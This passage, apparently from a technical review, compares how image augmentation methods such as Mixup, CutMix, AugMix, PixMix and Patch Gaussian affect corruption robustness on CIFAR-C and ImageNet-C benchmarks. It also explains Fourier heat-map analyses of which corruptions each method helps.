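| AugMix | 3.5 | 9.8 | 19.5 | 33.3 |

AugMix again has by far the lowest errors on corrupted images, although Mixup does better than in the 2019 comparison. On CIFAR-100-C, Mixup improved on plain training by 6.5 points here and by 5.8 with a ResNet-18, compared with an average of 3.0 in Hendrycks and colleagues' results.

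On CIFAR-10-C, all five CutMix runs of the Wide ResNet had higher errors than all five plain runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss. On CIFAR-100-C, all five had lower errors, but by only 1.1 points on average. With the ResNet-18, CutMix was slightly worse than plain training on both datasets, but the ranges of the five runs overlapped. The loss of 4.72 points that Chun and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100-C therefore looks specific to their much larger network or its longer training. CutMix consistently improves clean accuracy but brings little or no benefit on corrupted images.

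AugMix shows the opposite pattern on the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy from 77.7% to 77.0% but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 48.4% to 64.6%. *Puzzle Mix* found that, on a larger Wide ResNet, AugMix reduced clean error from 21.14% to 20.45% and error on CIFAR-100-C from 49.08% to 32.22%.

CutMix is also less accurate on corrupted images than newer methods of mixing two images. *S²-FracMix* (2026) tested CutMix and five other mixing methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. On corrupted images, CutMix had an accuracy of 46.66%, while the others scored between 50.58% and 53.84%. One of them, FMix, was almost four points better than CutMix on corrupted images despite having lower clean accuracy, 78.91% against 79.45%.

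AugMix's lead shrinks sharply on corruptions outside the standard set. In 2025, Siedel and colleagues compared AugMix with a combination of Mixup and CutMix, using label smoothing for every network. They tested the networks on the standard corruptions and on the CIFAR versions of C-bar, a set that Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike the standard one. The table gives errors, converted from accuracies, for the best of three runs.

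| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.45 | 29.50 | 51.89 | 53.34 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 25.39 | 19.71 | 46.96 | 41.90 |
| AugMix | 13.43 | 17.50 | 37.03 | 41.69 |
| TrivialAugment | 12.90 | 15.72 | 35.01 | 41.36 |

AugMix beats the combination of Mixup and CutMix by almost 10 points on CIFAR-100-C, but by only 0.21 on CIFAR-100-C-bar. On TinyImageNet, AugMix leads by 5.81 points on the usual corruptions and trails by 4.19 on the others. The combination has lower clean error than AugMix on all three datasets.

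These results don't separate Mixup's contribution from CutMix's. They suggest that much of AugMix's advantage on the CIFAR sets is specific to the 15 corruptions in those sets, even though none of AugMix's operations directly copies one of them. The ImageNet results of Yang and colleagues fit this, since Mixup's lead over AugMix was larger on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C.

### Which parts of AugMix help

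AugMix differs from plain training in its varied operations, its blending of several copies of each image, and its consistency loss. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their Wide ResNet without some of these parts.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
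| Blended chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Blended chains, with consistency loss (full AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

On CIFAR-10-C, full AugMix lowers the error by 15.7 points. A single random chain without blending accounts for 9.9 of them (63%). Blending adds 3.9 points without the consistency loss and 3.5 with it. The consistency loss adds 2.3 points without blending and 1.9 with it. On CIFAR-100-C, the random chain accounts for 9.7 of 17.4 points (56%). Blending adds 3.8 to 4.9 points there, and the consistency loss adds 2.8 to 3.9.

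Most of AugMix's gain on CIFAR therefore comes from varied operations rather than from mixing. On the same Wide ResNet, Mixup had an error of 22.3% on CIFAR-10-C and CutMix 27.1%, both higher than the error with a single random chain. The extra computation doesn't explain AugMix's lead either. Without the consistency loss, the network evaluates each training image only once, as with Mixup, and the error is still 9.2 points lower than Mixup's.

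TrivialAugment uses neither blending nor a consistency loss, yet it did slightly better than AugMix on all four corrupted CIFAR sets in experiments by Siedel and colleagues. Part of this advantage may come from its operations, which include contrast changes like those in the test sets.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which chooses from a policy tuned in advance, without the operations that overlap with the corruptions. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 23.9%, compared with 17.0% for random chains. This suggests that the random variety matters as well as the choice of operations, although removing operations from a tuned policy may also have weakened it.

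The reason blending helps is less clear. Blending combines different alterations in one picture, but it also makes them milder, because the original makes up half of the result on average. The experiment didn't test blending the original with only one chain, which would show how much of the benefit comes from milder alterations alone. More mixing is not always better, since combining AugMix with Mixup raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

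The exact blending weights seem to matter little. *AugMax* (2021) replaces AugMix's random mixture with an adversarial one, chosen to be difficult for the network. Erichson and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained with AugMax reached 90.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 65.75% on CIFAR-100-C. Their own AugMix networks reached 88.8% and 64.6%, so the adversarial mixture gained less than two points on each, though the figures come from different training runs.

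Erichson and colleagues tested AugMix with and without its consistency loss on CIFAR-100, again with a Wide ResNet. Training on AugMix images alone raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.4% to 64.0% but barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 79.0% to 79.1%. CutMix does the reverse, improving clean accuracy but not corruption robustness. Adding the consistency loss to AugMix raised accuracy further, to 66.9% on corrupted images and 80.5% on clean ones.

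### The original ImageNet result

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with AugMix. AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The CE fell for all 15 corruptions, and it fell most for contrast (from 79 to 58) and motion blur (from 84 to 66). AugMix excludes the plain contrast operation, but autocontrast and equalizing also change contrast, and averaging slightly shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. This may partly explain those two large drops.

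*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports lower mCEs for the same comparison, 76.7 for plain training and 65.3 for AugMix, with nearly unchanged clean errors of 23.9% and 22.5%. AugMix's gain is 11.4 points instead of 12.2, so it differs less between the two sources than the mCEs do.

Random operations without blending or a consistency loss helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR. They lowered the mCE by 4.5 points, to 76.1, which is 37% of AugMix's gain. The tuned AutoAugment policy did better than random operations on ImageNet, with an mCE of 72.7, but worse on CIFAR. Blending and the consistency loss may therefore matter more on ImageNet than on CIFAR.

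The AugMix and AutoAugment models trained for 180 passes through the data, twice as many as in the standard 90-pass scheme that the paper otherwise follows. Some of their advantage over the other methods could come from the longer training.

The AugMix paper does not compare AugMix with Mixup or CutMix on ImageNet. In experiments by Chun and colleagues, Mixup lowered the mCE by 5.67 points, less than half the reduction reported for AugMix, but those networks were trained for 300 epochs under a different scheme.

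Erichson and colleagues later tested all the methods on ImageNet-C with the same procedure, using ResNet-50s trained and published by others. The unnormalized error on corrupted images was 60.8% with plain training, 59.0% with CutMix, 53.8% with Mixup and 51.7% with AugMix. The order is the same as on CIFAR-10-C except that CutMix is slightly better than plain training, and AugMix leads Mixup by only 2.1 points. On clean images, Mixup and AugMix both had 22.5% error, while CutMix had 21.4%. The CutMix figure matches that of the network Yun and colleagues trained for 300 epochs. It is probably the same network, in which case the published networks differ in training time as well as mixing method.

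## The PixMix comparison on ImageNet

In *PIXMIX*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) trained ImageNet models with Mixup, CutMix and AugMix on the same schedule and tested them on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. They compared these methods with their own, PixMix, which blends fractals and similar pictures into the training images without changing the labels. On ImageNet-C, AugMix beat Mixup by only 1.7 points of mCE. Mixup did better than AugMix on ImageNet-C-bar, and CutMix gained little on either set.

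### Set-up and overall results

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued training it with each method. They used 90 more passes through the data because regularization methods may need longer to converge. The learning rate started at 0.01, a tenth of the rate they used to train CIFAR networks from scratch, and fell gradually. They ran AugMix without its consistency loss, which requires a lot of computation.

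The table gives mCE for ImageNet-C and plain error for ImageNet-C-bar.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 |
| Cutout | 22.6 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 55.0 |
| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.8 | 59.8 |
| AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 |

The five augmented networks have almost the same clean error, but their mCEs span 12 points, so clean accuracy can't explain why some are more robust to corruption. CutMix lowered the clean error by 1.0 point and the mCE by 0.4. On ImageNet-C-bar, corruption added 36.9 points to the CutMix network's error and 37.1 to the plain network's, so CutMix's small advantage there is about the same as on clean images.

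CutMix's clean gain was about twice as large in the experiments that trained from scratch for 300 passes, so fine-tuning probably doesn't show its full benefit. Its mCE was 0.74 points worse than plain training's in the 2019 test by Chun and colleagues, and 0.4 points better in the PixMix comparison. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and together they suggest that CutMix's overall effect on ImageNet-C is close to zero.

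A training method can also improve corruption robustness while reducing clean accuracy. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues found that training on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs redrawn in other visual styles raised the clean error to 25.4% but lowered the mCE to 70.9, almost the same as AugMix's.

AugMix lowered the mCE by 7.2 points, compared with 12.2 in its original paper, where it used the consistency loss and trained for 180 passes. Its lead over Mixup is also modest, at 1.7 points of mCE. That is about 1.3 points of plain error, using the ratio between the two measures in Carratino and colleagues' results, and slightly less than Mixup's 1.5-point lead on ImageNet-C-bar. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues report one result per method on ImageNet, without error bars, so neither lead is certain.

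*IPMix* (2023) reports a later comparison using 180 passes, with mCEs of 78.6 for plain training, 77.2 for CutMix and 68.5 for AugMix. Its figures for Mixup (76.5) and Cutout (73.1) appear to be swapped, since the PixMix paper has 72.7 for Mixup and 76.9 for Cutout. If so, AugMix leads Mixup by 4.6 points after the longer training. On ImageNet-C-bar, Mixup and AugMix had nearly the same error, 54.1% and 54.3%. The comparison may not be fully independent, because the clean errors for plain training, Cutout, Mixup and CutMix are identical to those in the PixMix paper despite the doubled training time.

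### Did the plain network get the extra training?

The plain network in the PixMix paper may be the pre-trained ResNet-50 without fine-tuning. Erichson and colleagues tested a publicly available ResNet-50, and its clean error matches that of the PixMix baseline, as does its error on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its ten scores on ImageNet-P, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-P, also match after rounding.

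If they are the same network, the plain network was trained for 90 fewer passes than the others, and part of each method's gain could come from the extra training. This matters most for Cutout and CutMix, whose gains in mCE are only 1.3 and 0.4 points. It doesn't affect comparisons between the augmented networks.

The ImageNet-C results match less closely. The PixMix baseline's mCE is 1.5 points higher than the one Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for a standard ResNet-50, though differences in image preparation could explain this.

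### Mixup and AugMix on each corruption

The next table gives the CE for each ImageNet-C corruption. It leaves out CutMix, because the paper's CutMix entries appear to be wrong.

| Corruption | Plain | Mixup | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 78 | 69 | 69 | 53 |
| Shot noise | 80 | 72 | 70 | 52 |
| Impulse noise | 80 | 73 | 70 | 51 |
| Defocus blur | 79 | 76 | 72 | 73 |
| Frosted glass blur | 90 | 90 | 88 | 88 |
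| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 78 | 71 | 77 |
| Snow | 80 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| Frost | 78 | 68 | 74 | 64 |
| Fog | 69 | 62 | 58 | 58 |
| Brightness | 62 | 59 | 58 | 56 |
| Contrast | 75 | 64 | 59 | 53 |
| Elastic stretching | 88 | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 76 | 71 | 73 | 69 |
| JPEG compression | 78 | 73 | 72 | 70 |

Mixup's gains were uneven. It lowered the CE by 11 points on contrast, 10 on frost, 9 on Gaussian noise and 7 on fog, but by only 2 on zoom blur and elastic stretching, and not at all on frosted glass blur. The average gain was 8.0 points on noise, 6.8 on weather, 5.8 on digital corruptions and 2.3 on blur.

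In the test by Chun and colleagues, Mixup improved mCE by 5.67 points, close to the 5.5 here, but its result on blur improved by 5.1 points. This may be because they trained on blends from the start and for much longer. Mixup is therefore not always weak on blur.

Blur also accounts for most of AugMix's lead over Mixup. Summed over the 15 corruptions, the lead is 25 points, of which 16 come from the four kinds of blur, including 7 from zoom blur. Mixup does better by 6 points on frost and by 2 on pixelation. The two methods tie on Gaussian noise and snow.

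How each method makes its pictures could explain part of this. AugMix's averaged copies look somewhat blurred, whereas Mixup overlays two pictures, keeping the outlines of both but lowering their contrast. Frost and fog also cover the picture with something else. The experiment did not test this explanation, and AugMix's better result on fog counts against it.

Erichson and colleagues report accuracy on each corruption for published networks, including an AugMix network. AugMix again beat Mixup on all four kinds of blur, by 7.3 percentage points on average, and Mixup again did better on frost, by 1.7 points. On fog, Mixup had 57.5% accuracy and AugMix 47.1%, the reverse of the PixMix result. The pixelation result also reversed, with AugMix 5.2 points ahead. AugMix's advantage on blur and Mixup's on frost thus appear in both sets of networks, but the results on fog and pixelation seem to depend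 on how the networks were trained or tested.

### The duplicated CutMix row

The 2021 preprint of the PixMix paper lists the same 15 per-corruption values for CutMix as for plain training. They average 78.3, which fits the plain network's mCE of 78.2 but not CutMix's 77.8. For every other method, the average is within about 0.1 points of the stated mCE. The CutMix and plain networks also differ in clean error and on ImageNet-C-bar, so identical results on all 15 corruptions are very unlikely. The most likely explanation is a copying error, so the CutMix row is not evidence about CutMix's performance on each corruption.

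The code repository for the conference version, *PixMix* (2022), links to trained PixMix networks but lists none for CutMix, so other researchers cannot use it to recompute the missing values.

Erichson and colleagues provide the best substitute, although their CutMix network has a different training history. It was more accurate than the plain network on all three kinds of noise (by 4.6 to 7.1 percentage points) and on fog (by 4.5 points). It was less accurate on pixelation (36.4% versus 44.8%), JPEG compression (51.2% versus 53.4%) and frosted glass blur (25.4% versus 26.8%).

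Pixelation is therefore a strong candidate for the cause of the unexplained loss on digital corruptions in the 2019 test. The 8.4-point drop here is several times the usual spread between random seeds.

The noise results are harder to reconcile, because CutMix hurt performance on noise in the 2019 ImageNet test but improved it in this one. On CIFAR-10, Erichson and colleagues found that CutMix lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 46.4% to 29.5% on Gaussian noise and from 59.2% to 42.2% on shot noise. The JPEG compression results are more consistent, as CutMix also lowered that network's accuracy on JPEG images, from 79.3% to 71.5%. CutMix's average effect on ImageNet-C is near zero because gains and losses of several points largely cancel, and its effect on noise can change direction between tests.

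### Results on ImageNet-C-bar

The PixMix paper has a separate table for ImageNet-C-bar. The CutMix values in that table differ from the plain network's and average 59.7, consistent with the stated 59.8. The figures below are error rates in percent.

| Corruption | Plain | Mixup | CutMix | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 62 | 58 | 64 | 51 | 40 |
| Plasma noise | 77 | 68 | 77 | 71 | 48 |
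| Checkerboard | 55 | 49 | 47 | 48 | 48 |
| Concentric waves | 86 | 80 | 85 | 83 | 48 |
| Single-frequency pattern | 80 | 72 | 80 | 76 | 47 |
| Brown noise | 45 | 38 | 46 | 42 | 34 |
| Perlin noise | 41 | 36 | 41 | 38 | 37 |
| Sparkles | 38 | 35 | 35 | 36 | 33 |
| Inverse sparkles | 78 | 71 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Refraction | 48 | 44 | 47 | 45 | 44 |

CutMix's largest gain was on the checkerboard corruption, where it lowered the error from 55% to 47%. This corruption hides squares of the picture in a regular pattern, so CutMix's training on partly covered objects may have helped. Cutout, which also covers parts of objects, had an error of 49%. But Mixup and AugMix, which never cover a region completely, did about as well, so covering objects during training isn't necessary for the gain.

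On the other nine corruptions, CutMix lowered the average error by only about 0.6 points. Its error was slightly higher than that of plain training on blue noise, which is fine-grained (64% against 62%), and on brown noise, which is coarse (46% against 45%). It did not change the error on plasma noise, Perlin noise or the single-frequency pattern.

Mixup improved on plain training for all ten corruptions, by 3 to 9 points, and beat AugMix on eight of them. AugMix was better on the other two, by 1 point on checkerboard and 7 points on blue noise. Without blue noise, Mixup's average lead would grow from about 1.4 points to 2.3.

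On CIFAR, unlike on ImageNet, AugMix did better than Mixup on the unusual corruptions. In the same paper, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues found errors of 22.1% for Mixup and 16.4% for AugMix on the CIFAR-10 version of C-bar, and 49.8% and 41.2% on the CIFAR-100 version. Which method does better therefore depends on both the dataset and the choice of corruptions.

### Mixing in a second picture without changing the label

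PixMix takes its second pictures from a collection of 14,230 fractals, which are patterns with structure at many scales, and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic pictures that each strongly activate one unit of a trained network. Neither belongs to any ImageNet class, so a photograph of a cat with a fractal blended in keeps its full cat label.

For each training image, the algorithm first applies a random alteration, such as a rotation, with probability one half. It then picks a random number of mixing rounds, from zero to four. Each round blends in either an altered copy of the original photograph or a picture from the collection, with equal probability. About 61% of training images therefore contain at least one fractal or feature visualization.

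Each round either adds or multiplies the two pictures. The weights appear in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*, part of a software library that has its own version of the method. For addition, the code rescales pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and computes

a·x + b·z

where x is the current picture and z is the one to blend in. At the strength Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues used for ImageNet, a averages 0.8 and b averages 0.2 in one of the code's two settings. In the other, the averages are 1.2 and −0.2, so the code subtracts a little of the second picture. If a photograph's pixel is 0.4 and the fractal's is −0.6, the first setting gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.20, and the second gives 1.2 × 0.4 − 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.60. Multiplication uses the same kind of weights as exponents.

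A single PixMix round alters an image nearly as much as Mixup, whose smaller weight averages 0.25 when α is 1. Yet PixMix lowered the mCE from 78.2 to 65.8, more than twice Mixup's reduction, and had a slightly lower clean error. A network can therefore become robust even when a second, unrelated picture is mixed into its training images.

Most of PixMix's advantage over AugMix comes from the three kinds of noise, which account for 53 points of its 78-point lead in CE, summed over all corruptions. It does worse than AugMix by 3 points on motion blur and 6 on zoom blur. On ImageNet-C-bar, PixMix lowered the error most on concentric waves, single-frequency patterns and plasma noise, by 29 to 38 points each.

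PixMix's results on brightness and contrast call for some caution, because the training command in the *PixMix* repository switches on all image operations, which probably include the brightness and contrast changes that AugMix leaves out. This wouldn't explain the gains on noise.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues also varied which pictures PixMix blends in on CIFAR-100. Error on CIFAR-100-C was 50.0% with plain training and 30.5% with full PixMix. Blending in only unrelated pictures (fractals and feature visualizations) gave an error of 31.1%, lower than the 34.1% from blending in only altered copies of the same image.

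The PixMix paper also tested the method with photographs collected from the web in place of the fractals and feature visualizations. The corruption error was 34.5%, about the same as with altered copies alone, so the photographs did not clearly help or harm corruption robustness. The clean error fell slightly, from 19.9% to 19.6%. Mixup, which also blends in photographs but mixes the labels, had an error of 48.0% on CIFAR-100-C in the same paper, and CutMix had 51.5%.

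These experiments don't show that keeping the label caused PixMix's advantage. PixMix also alters its images, repeats the mixing and sometimes multiplies or subtracts pictures, none of which Mixup does. Running PixMix with mixed labels would separate the effect of the labels from that of the images, but Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues did not report this test.

Even mixing in patches can help when the label stays the same. *IPMix* describes a method that combines fractals with the training image in several ways, including within small squares and strips. A ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet had an mCE of 63.0 and a clean error of 22.2%, compared with 65.1 and 22.8% without the patches. Unlike CutMix, the method often blends the two pictures inside a patch instead of replacing one with the other.

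## Fourier measurements of which corruptions an augmentation helps

Mixup helped far more with noise and contrast than with blur in the PixMix comparison, a difference that an average over all corruptions hides. Yin and colleagues proposed in 2019 that spatial frequency explains many such differences. They suggested that training can make a network rely more on coarse or fine detail, and that the network then does worse on corruptions that alter the detail it relies on.

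The Fourier measurements were meant to explain a trade-off that earlier researchers had seen with two other kinds of training. One adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and the other, adversarial training, uses images with worst-case changes. Both improve accuracy on images with noise and many kinds of blur, but reduce it on images with fog or low contrast.

The explanation assumes that both coarse and fine detail help a network classify clean images. To check this, Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse detail and removes the fine, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Accuracy was still above 30% with aggressive low-pass filtering, which made the images look like simple blobs of colour, and above 50% with aggressive high-pass filtering, which left detail that people could hardly see.

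Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, filtered only the test images, which shows what an ordinary network depends on. When they removed all but the lowest frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, leaving only coarse detail, a plain ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 18.6%. A network they had trained to rely on low frequencies still reached 78.3%, so coarse detail was enough to classify most of the images. Its accuracy on unfiltered images was only 87.1%, however. On CIFAR-10, fine detail adds several points of clean accuracy, but a network that depends on it can fail when it is missing.

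### How a Fourier heat map works

A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies disturb a network most. Yin and colleagues made theirs in four steps:

1. Choose a single wave pattern, U(i,j), which looks like evenly spaced light and dark stripes. The numbers i and j set the spacing and direction of the stripes. Scale the pattern so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is 1.
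2. Add the wave to every test image X, giving X + r·v·U(i,j). The number v sets the strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. Each colour channel gets its own r.
3. Measure the network's error on the altered images.
4. Colour the point (i,j) of the chart according to that error, then repeat with the next wave.

The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the chart and the highest at the edges. All the waves have the same norm, so differences in error come from the waves' frequency and direction, not their strength.

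In an invented example, a row of four pixels each has the value 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The finest wave of norm 1 is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and a coarser one is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). With v = 0.2 and r = 1, the fine wave changes the row to 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and the coarse one changes it to 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3. Both waves change every pixel by 0.1.

Yin and colleagues used a norm of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet. These norms change a typical pixel by about 32 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and about 18 on ImageNet, so the stripes are visible but people can still recognize the object.

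The plain networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues added random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. With noise in the lowest band, the plain network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network, but with noise in high bands it made far more.

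### Measuring the frequencies of a corruption

The heat map describes the network. To describe a corruption C, Yin and colleagues subtracted each original picture X from its corrupted version C(X). They then used the Fourier transform to find the strength of each wave in the difference, and averaged the results over many pictures.

This method classes lower contrast as a low-frequency corruption. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the image's average brightness by the same proportion, so the change is a fainter, inverted copy of the image, and images consist mostly of low frequencies.

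Yin and colleagues also reduced each corruption to a single number, the share of its energy at high frequencies:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

H is a high-pass filter, and the double bars stand for the norm. Suppose a corruption brightens four pixels by 0.15, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05. This change is an even brightening of 0.1 plus a fine wave that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05. The squares of the four changes sum to 0.05, and the squares of the wave's four values sum to 0.01, so the high-frequency share is 20%.

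For CIFAR-10, the filter removed only the lowest frequencies and kept 729 of the 1,024 frequency components as "high frequency." Noise spread evenly over all frequencies therefore has a high-frequency share of about 71%.

Yin and colleagues plotted each corruption's high-frequency share against the change in accuracy from a training method. Noise training, adversarial training and placing a low-pass filter in front of the network all tended to improve accuracy on corruptions with a large high-frequency share and reduce it on those with a small share.

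### Noise training, filters and AutoAugment on ImageNet

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50s on clean ImageNet pictures and on some of the 12 corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested. The networks in the two filter columns had a filter in front of them during training and testing.

| | Plain | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
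| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 68.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |
| Average of 12 | 50.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 | 47.9 | 58.8 |

Noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by almost 25 points, which is unsurprising because the network had trained on that corruption. The 10-point gain on frosted glass blur is better evidence for the frequency explanation, since this blur looks nothing like noise but also affects mainly fine detail. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on foggy images and 9 on low-contrast images.

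The filters give a cleaner test because they change which frequencies reach the network without adding anything to the training images. The low-pass filter, which kept only 4% of the frequency components, raised accuracy on frosted glass blur by 18 points and lowered it on fog by 17. The high-pass filter removed less than 1% of the components, including the overall brightness, and had the opposite effect, improving accuracy only on fog and contrast. On CIFAR-10, however, a high-pass filter reduced accuracy on every corruption, though less on the low-frequency ones.

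AutoAugment avoided most of this trade-off. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, it improved accuracy on all 12 ImageNet corruptions except zoom blur. On CIFAR-10-C, it improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions except pixelation and raised the average from 77.3% to 86.1%. They concluded that a varied set of alterations protects against a wider range of corruptions than a single kind of noise does. However, the AutoAugment network was more sensitive than the plain one at some frequencies.

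### Noise with the frequencies of fog

Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption does not always help against that corruption. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with fog, which mainly changes low frequencies. They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency in a picture, then generated random "fog noise" with the same typical strength at every frequency. Training on this noise made the network much worse at classifying foggy pictures.

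| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with plain training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Accuracy with fog-noise training | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The loss grew from 5 points in the lightest fog to 28 in the heaviest, even though the network had become better at handling low-frequency waves, according to its heat map. A heat map can therefore be misleading even about a corruption made up of the frequencies where the network improved.

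Yin and colleagues suggest that this happens because most of a natural image's energy is at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse detail. In their filtering experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. On this view, training with noise teaches a network to ignore the frequencies where the noise is strong, which hurts accuracy less when those frequencies are high than when they are low.

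Another possible reason is that fog noise matches real fog only in the strength of each wave. The waves in real fog combine into a smooth haze that usually lightens the dark parts of a picture, whereas those in fog noise have random, independent strengths, and the noise darkens a picture as often as it lightens it. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the asymmetry.

A CIFAR-10 experiment by Yin and colleagues also suggests that fog is unusually hard to train for. They trained networks on all but one of the corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Compared with plain training, this raised accuracy from 56.8% to 85.0% on frosted glass blur and from 73.2% to 93.7% on pixelation, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog. Plain training already did well on fog, which left less room for improvement. Accuracy on contrast, another low-frequency corruption, rose from 82.3% to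 90.2%.

Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a network can rely on low frequencies without becoming less accurate on foggy images. They calculated how much the training loss changes when each pixel changes slightly, used the Fourier transform to split this sensitivity by frequency, and penalized the share at medium and high frequencies. The penalty pushes a network to rely on coarse detail without changing its training images. They tested ResNet-50s on 25 ImageNet classes at the second corruption severity level.

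| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.6 | 59.2 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Pushed towards low frequencies | 83.8 | 71.5 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial | 81.8 | 58.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 |

The penalty favoring low frequencies improved accuracy on defocus blur by 12 points, as the frequency explanation predicts, but it also slightly improved accuracy on fog. A weaker version of the penalty lowered fog accuracy by about a point. Noise training lowered it by 10 points and adversarial training by 31, so these losses probably don't come from a preference for coarse detail alone. The low-pass filter in the earlier experiment also reduced fog accuracy, but it removed fine detail completely, whereas the penalty only discourages reliance on it.

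### Noise confined to a patch

Cutout improves clean accuracy but usually not corruption robustness, while noise training does the reverse. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) combined the two by adding Gaussian noise only inside a randomly placed square. Patch Gaussian becomes ordinary noise training when the square is very large, and acts much like Cutout when the noise is strong enough to destroy everything in the square.

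The next table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10-C column shows each network's errors as a percentage of the plain network's, and the ImageNet-C column shows the usual mCE.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C relative error | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2 | 100.0 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| Cutout | 96.8 | 126.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
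| Gaussian noise | 94.1 | 88.7 | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 |

On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian improved both clean accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet, it made ResNet-50 more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The larger ResNet-200 kept its clean accuracy (78.7% with Patch Gaussian and 78.6% without), and its mCE fell from 67.5 to 60.4.

Cutout's large loss on CIFAR-10-C depended on the square size and the network. The network in the table trained with 12-pixel squares, and with 16-pixel squares the relative error was only 100.2. On another network, Shake-Shake, Cutout reduced errors on corrupted images by 5% to 9%.

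Much of Patch Gaussian's gain on ImageNet-C came from noise, which it trains on. Excluding the three noise corruptions from the average, it lowered corruption error from 76.3 to 73.6. The results on fog and contrast are more informative about frequency. On uncompressed ImageNet pictures, whole-image noise led to 7% more errors than plain training in fog and 5% more at low contrast, while Patch Gaussian led to 2% fewer in fog and 4% fewer at low contrast. Confining the same kind of noise to a patch therefore removed the trade-off.

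Gontijo Lopes and colleagues looked for the reason with two kinds of heat map, one showing how much each wave changed the output of the network's first layer and the other showing the final error. In the network trained with whole-image noise, the first layer hardly responded to high frequencies, so little fine detail reached later layers. In the network trained with Cutout, the first layer responded strongly to fine detail, but high-frequency waves still caused many errors. The network trained with Patch Gaussian also let fine detail through its first layer, but its predictions were less sensitive to high-frequency waves.

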